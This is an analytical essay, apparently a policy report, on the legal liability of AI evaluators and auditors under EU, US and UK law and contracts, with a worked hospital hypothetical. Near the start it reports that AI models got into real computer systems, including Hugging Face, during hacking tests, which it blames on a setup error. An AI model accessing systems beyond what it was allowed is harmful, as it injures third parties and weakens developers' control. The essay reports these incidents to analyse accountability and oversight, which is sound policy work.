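No claim, prosecution or court ruling against an AI evaluator had come to light by early December 2026. Two prominent lawsuits over the year's AI incidents name only developers. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported in September that a public interest law group had sued OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The group argued that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Platkin LLP, 2026) seeks a court order instead of compensation. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they aim to halt further development.

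The legal position of evaluators therefore depends on general law, a few new statutes that courts have yet to interpret, and contracts that outsiders rarely see.

### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, is probably the evaluator closest to a lawsuit. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) adds Google to the list and reports that Irregular traces all the breaches to one issue. In an interview quoted in *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, 2026), chief executive Dan Lahav blamed isolation controls that nobody had configured for the tests. He said Irregular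 fixed the fault the same day.

A company whose systems a model entered during a test could sue Irregular for running the test carelessly. This is simpler than suing over careless advice, because the company does not have to show that anyone relied on a statement. But the company's losses would mostly be the cost of investigating and cleaning up, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also lets victims sue, but only if someone intended the access. Intent is hard to show when the access resulted from a badly configured test, and courts have yet to decide whether a model's intent counts as its operator's.

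Some victims might never learn that they had a claim. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), Anthropic said that two of the three organisations whose systems its models entered had not noticed.

### What developers must do about outside tests

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Most leading American developers signed the part on safety, though Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could cause large-scale harm. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

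After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access. Signatories may not sue these evaluators or cut them off for testing in good faith and publishing the results, and can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse users' data or use their findings to make threats. These protections are part of the rules on monitoring models already on the market, and do not clearly extend to an evaluator who tests a model under contract before release, when a warning would be most useful.

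California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. It does not require outside tests. The developer must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the act limits to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer owes these duties to the state, whose attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not allow injured people to sue and gives evaluators no rights.

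New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is very similar to California's law, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations but lacks California's whistleblower protection.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits. From 1 January 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows the law's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which may black out trade secrets and security details before publishing the report and sending it to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. But the developer must keep that version for as long as it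 deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so a court could order the developer to produce it in a lawsuit.

The Illinois audit checks whether the developer follows its own framework, not whether the model is dangerous. If a framework allows a 2 per cent chance of disaster, an honest auditor can pass a developer that stays within that limit. TÜV Rheinland's approval of PIP's quality system was similarly limited.

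### What auditors owe, and to whom

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. The first bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered audit from 2029 without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The auditor must give the audited company a signed report that covers the scope, the results, how to fix each deficiency, and the limits of the audit, including any gaps in access. The auditor must also keep the records for ten years. It may not audit its own work, and its staff may not look for a job with the company during the audit. Ordinary payment by the company does not count as a conflict of interest.

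Auditors owe these duties to the client and the state. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration and face a referral to the attorney general. The law does not require the auditor to warn anyone else, carry insurance or compensate victims, and it does not shield the auditor from lawsuits. It covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A nonprofit that measures what a model can do, such as METR, would not normally have to register.

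The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to create, by 2028, a process for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers do not have to hire one. A designated organisation may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. It must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding. If somebody later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

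Other legislators have proposed licences. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would require the federal government to license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has told a state commission to study licensing (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* and a bill before the Minnesota Legislature would each create a state licence. In December, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on the Assure Act, a California proposal to station auditors inside the companies.

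### Contracts between evaluators and developers

Contracts fill most of the gaps in these laws. When METR's staff first tested GPT-4 and Claude, they were under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or responsibility to disclose their findings, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR said then that nobody should describe the work as an audit. Terms have improved since. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure and negotiate the agreements for its 2026 pilot with four developers.

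A developer's right to review a report may be a chance to correct factual errors, a power to remove confidential details, or a veto. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting developers correct factual errors, with safeguards against any influence on the conclusions. The power to remove confidential details can become a veto when most of the evidence is confidential, as METR warned readers about its test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

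A liability cap in an evaluator's contract with a developer binds only the developer. If the evaluator charges $300,000 and caps its liability at that fee, a victim who never signed the contract could still win $5 million from it. To cover such claims, the evaluator needs an indemnity, which is a promise by the developer to pay them, but after a disaster the developer may have no money left. In ordinary commercial contracts, the supplier often indemnifies the customer, so a small evaluator that signs a developer's standard supplier terms could end up promising to cover claims against a much richer developer.

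Researchers have also asked for safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who test in good faith. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue such researchers or suspend their accounts. Brundage and colleagues want legislators and developers to protect auditors who follow good practice "while avoiding a liability gap". That condition matters because a safe harbour against victims' claims would leave victims to bear the losses from the auditor's mistakes. A safe harbour against the developer makes it easier to report bad news and leaves victims' claims intact.

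### When confidentiality stops a warning

In August, Martin asked Irregular whether the fault had affected any other clients, and it declined to say. According to Constantin, Irregular says it told the four developers in late July, and the developers went public separately, with Google last. Outsiders cannot tell whether Irregular's contracts allowed it to warn the hacked organisations itself.

Under English law, an evaluator who breaks a promise of confidence can argue that the public interest justified it. In *W v Egdell* (1990), lawyers for a man who had killed five people asked a psychiatrist to support his move out of a secure hospital. The psychiatrist found him still dangerous, so the lawyers dropped the application and withheld the report. The psychiatrist sent it to the hospital, and a copy reached the government. The Court of Appeal held that he had acted lawfully, because the danger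 was real and he had told only the responsible authorities. The trial judge had said he could not lawfully have sold the story to a newspaper. By analogy, an evaluator could more safely take a suppressed warning to a ministry than to the press.

American law gives evaluators less protection. A federal statute protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law, and releasing a risky model may not break any law. Federal employees who reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, which would deter a tester at CAISI from warning the public on her own initiative.

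Britain also voids contract terms to the extent that they would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include reporting a danger to someone's health or safety. But the danger must be "likely", which an employment appeal tribunal interpreted in 2004 as more probable than not. A 2 per cent risk might fail that test, although a 2 per cent chance of death arguably already endangers a person.

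An AI evaluator may be allowed to warn people about a model without having a legal duty to do so. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatened a particular woman had to take reasonable care to protect her. Four years later the same court refused to extend that duty to threats against the public at large. An AI evaluator can seldom name the people a model will hurt, so a court would probably find no duty to warn them.

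An earlier version of the California registration law would have let auditors disclose confidential information in response to a subpoena or an official inquiry, among other exceptions, according to a California Assembly analysis. An auditor who spotted a danger would still have had to wait for a request. The final law dropped the rule, so the contract determines what an auditor may disclose. Evaluators could ask for contract clauses that give them the right to report a serious danger to a named government body and to correct any public description of their findings.

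### A worked case

Suppose an evaluator tells a developer in confidence that its new model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a fatal failure in a hospital's computer network within a year. The developer changes nothing, announces that outside tests found the model safe, and releases it. A hospital group reads the announcement and lets the model run its network. Eight months later the network fails, four patients die, and the group loses $10 million.

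The evaluator faces almost no legal risk. To prove manslaughter by gross negligence, an English prosecutor must show a duty of care, a breach of it, a risk of death that was serious and obvious at the time, and conduct bad enough to be criminal. An evaluator who reported an honest figure to the only party able to act on it has breached no duty. Italian law requires only ordinary carelessness, but the L'Aquila conviction depended on statements that reached the victims, and the evaluator's statements never reached them. The position is the same for nonprofits, paid auditors and state institutes.

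A claim against the evaluator for negligent misstatement fails for similar reasons. The hospital relied on the developer's statement, and the evaluator's own statement was accurate. The hospital has a good claim against the developer, whose announcement was false, and the evaluator's report would be its best evidence. California's ban on misleading statements might not apply, because a failure that kills four people is too small to count as catastrophic.

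A federal institute in the United States could also rely on two exceptions to government liability, one for discretionary functions and one for claims that arise out of misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the misrepresentation exception barred a claim by a couple who had overpaid for a house after a careless government inspection. Courts have applied this exception mainly to financial losses. Federal employees are also personally immune from negligence claims over their official work.

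Britain's AI Security Institute has no such defences in UK courts, so it would have to show that it owed no duty or did not breach it. If the hospital were American and sued in an American court, the institute could rely on the law of foreign state immunity, which contains nearly the same two exceptions.

### If the evaluator sees the announcement and stays silent

The nonprofit is still fairly safe, because staying silent about someone else's false statement is not normally a legal wrong. The scientists at L'Aquila did not publicly correct the official's interview, and the courts acquitted them. This could change if the developer named the nonprofit as its evaluator and the nonprofit knew that a particular hospital was about to rely on the claim. A judge might then find that the nonprofit had taken some responsibility for the claim.

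A paid auditor is in a weaker position. Under their professional standards, financial auditors should try to stop people relying on an audit report they have learned is unreliable. The new California law requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and lets accountants do this work under their own rules. A claimant would argue that when a client misrepresents an AI auditor's findings, the auditor should likewise try to stop people relying on the client's account.

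The British institute's liability would depend on whether it had made matters worse. Saying nothing probably would not count as doing so, but a minister who repeated the developer's claim might well create a duty. A confidentiality clause is at most a partial excuse for silence, since a sentence such as "we did not conclude that this model is safe" reveals no trade secret.

### If the evaluator called the model safe

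If the evaluator published the word "safe" while believing the risk was 2 per cent, the hospital could sue for fraud, and neither a disclaimer nor the limits on negligent misstatement would protect a private evaluator. But if the evaluator honestly thought a 2 per cent risk was safe enough, the claim would be for carelessness.

To recover its financial loss, the hospital would have to be among the readers the evaluator meant to guide, under *Caparo* and similar American rules. A nonprofit evaluator may have an extra defence in American law, because the usual rule covers only people who supply information in the course of business or with a financial interest. English law has no such requirement, and the bank in *Hedley Byrne* charged nothing for its reference.

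Courts are more willing to find a duty for the deaths. If someone carelessly gives false information and another person acts on it, many American courts hold the first person liable for physical harm to anyone the action foreseeably endangers. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corporation* (1969), a California woman slipped in new shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. The court let her sue the publisher, which had neither made nor sold the shoes but had claimed to examine the products it endorsed. A paid auditor whose logo appears on a model would be in a very similar position.

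Criminal liability also becomes possible. An Italian prosecutor would compare the evaluator with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the L'Aquila official, and would have to prove that the hospital acted on the word "safe". An English prosecutor would still find a conviction difficult, because a 2 per cent chance over a year may not be an obvious and serious risk of death. Officials have no general immunity from such charges, even where the government is immune from civil claims.

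### If the evaluator skipped a test it had promised

An evaluator's failure to run a test it promised to run is the easiest failure to prove. Without such a promise, a claimant would have to show which tests a competent evaluator would have run. That would be hard because evaluation has few agreed methods, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to measure reliably what assessors intend to measure.

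The developer could sue a paid auditor for breach of contract. Victims could rely on an American rule that people who take on work to protect others, paid or unpaid, must do it with reasonable care if their failure increases the danger or somebody relies on the work. In New Zealand the evaluator might face a criminal charge like the one against Safe Business Solutions, the consultancy that never wrote its traffic plan. CAISI would probably keep its immunity, because its testing rests on voluntary agreements, not on specific rules that its officials must follow.

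An English manslaughter charge against an evaluator would probably fail. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist did not examine the back of a boy's eyes, where she would have seen signs of the illness that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the jury could consider only what was apparent at the time, not what the missing examination would have revealed. An evaluator who skipped a test could make the same argument.

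The civil claim would depend on proving causation. Suppose the skipped test had a 60 per cent chance of exposing the weakness, and the developer would then have fixed it nine times in ten. The test would then have had a 54 per cent chance of preventing the deaths, just above the civil threshold of 50 per cent. If the developer would have acted only half the time, the chance falls to 30 per cent and the claim fails. This developer had already ignored one warning and then lied about it, which strengthens the careless evaluator's defence because it is strong evidence that the developer would have ignored another.

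### Liability for developers only

An EU directive on product liability, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for deaths and injuries without proof of carelessness. It also lists importers and others in the supply chain as potentially liable, but not evaluators.

The best argument for this arrangement is that the developer controls the model, its safeguards and its release, and collects the revenue. Evaluators can also be frank if they don't have to fear lawsuits. The main objection is that evaluators would have as little reason to investigate thoroughly as TÜV had when it audited the breast implant maker PIP.

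Liability also gives developers a reason not to commission risk tests. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence law as the main basis for suing AI developers, but expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks. Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening, and the developer would owe $500 million in damages if it had ignored a written warning but $250 million if no warning existed. By not commissioning the test that would produce the warning, the developer saves $5 million on average. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough, and that government institutions or neutral outside experts must have the power to check developers' work beforehand. The Illinois law applies part of this remedy by making the audit compulsory.

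### Immunity in exchange for audits

The California bill that set up verification organisations originally offered developers legal protection in exchange for certification. In the version that CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model held an approved body's certification when the injury occurred. The victim could have tried to rebut this presumption. Pillsbury, a law firm, described the 2025 bill as a "certification shield".

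The best argument for the shield is that developers would volunteer for scrutiny, and that they and their customers would know in advance what counted as careful. But the shield would also make a certificate valuable. If a certificate cut a developer's expected damages from $500 million to $250 million, the developer could afford to keep looking until it found a lenient certifier.

The certifier might not have benefited either. The presumption protected the developer, so victims who could not overcome it would have looked for someone else to sue, as PIP's patients did after the company went bankrupt. California's final wording avoids this by letting the judge or jury decide how much weight to give an audit.

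### Duties on auditors, with compulsory insurance

Insurance would compensate victims even if the auditor were too small to pay, and insurers would have a reason to charge careless auditors more. Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with accountants and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books. The case shows that an auditor can have a great deal to lose from a bad audit, but that the threat of loss does not always prevent one.

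The main objection to holding evaluators liable is that they would leave the field or say less. Suppose an evaluator reviews ten models a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that leads to $1 billion in claims, and a court holds it liable for the whole sum in one disaster out of twenty. Its expected cost is $10 million a year, which could exceed a nonprofit's budget. Insurers have no record of such disasters to base a price on, so they might charge more or refuse cover.

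The field cannot easily spare any evaluators. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has required an audit from a profession that does not exist. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some evaluators want tests during training because a model can do harm before its release. Such tests would add to evaluators' work.

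Capping claims against the evaluator at $50 million would remove most of its expected cost, reducing it to $500,000 a year. It would also help to narrow the duty, so that an auditor could be liable for skipping a promised test, hiding a result or publishing a conclusion it did not believe, but not for a bad outcome after an honest probability estimate. The law would also have to set a minimum for testing, as the EU now does for medical device inspections. California already sets minimum contents for the report, which must disclose its gaps, but only the client has a right to receive it.

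This seems the best of the three approaches if developers also remain liable, because it penalises auditors only for conduct they control. Illinois's compulsory audits start in 2028 and California's registration in 2029, so legislators have at least a year to add such a rule.
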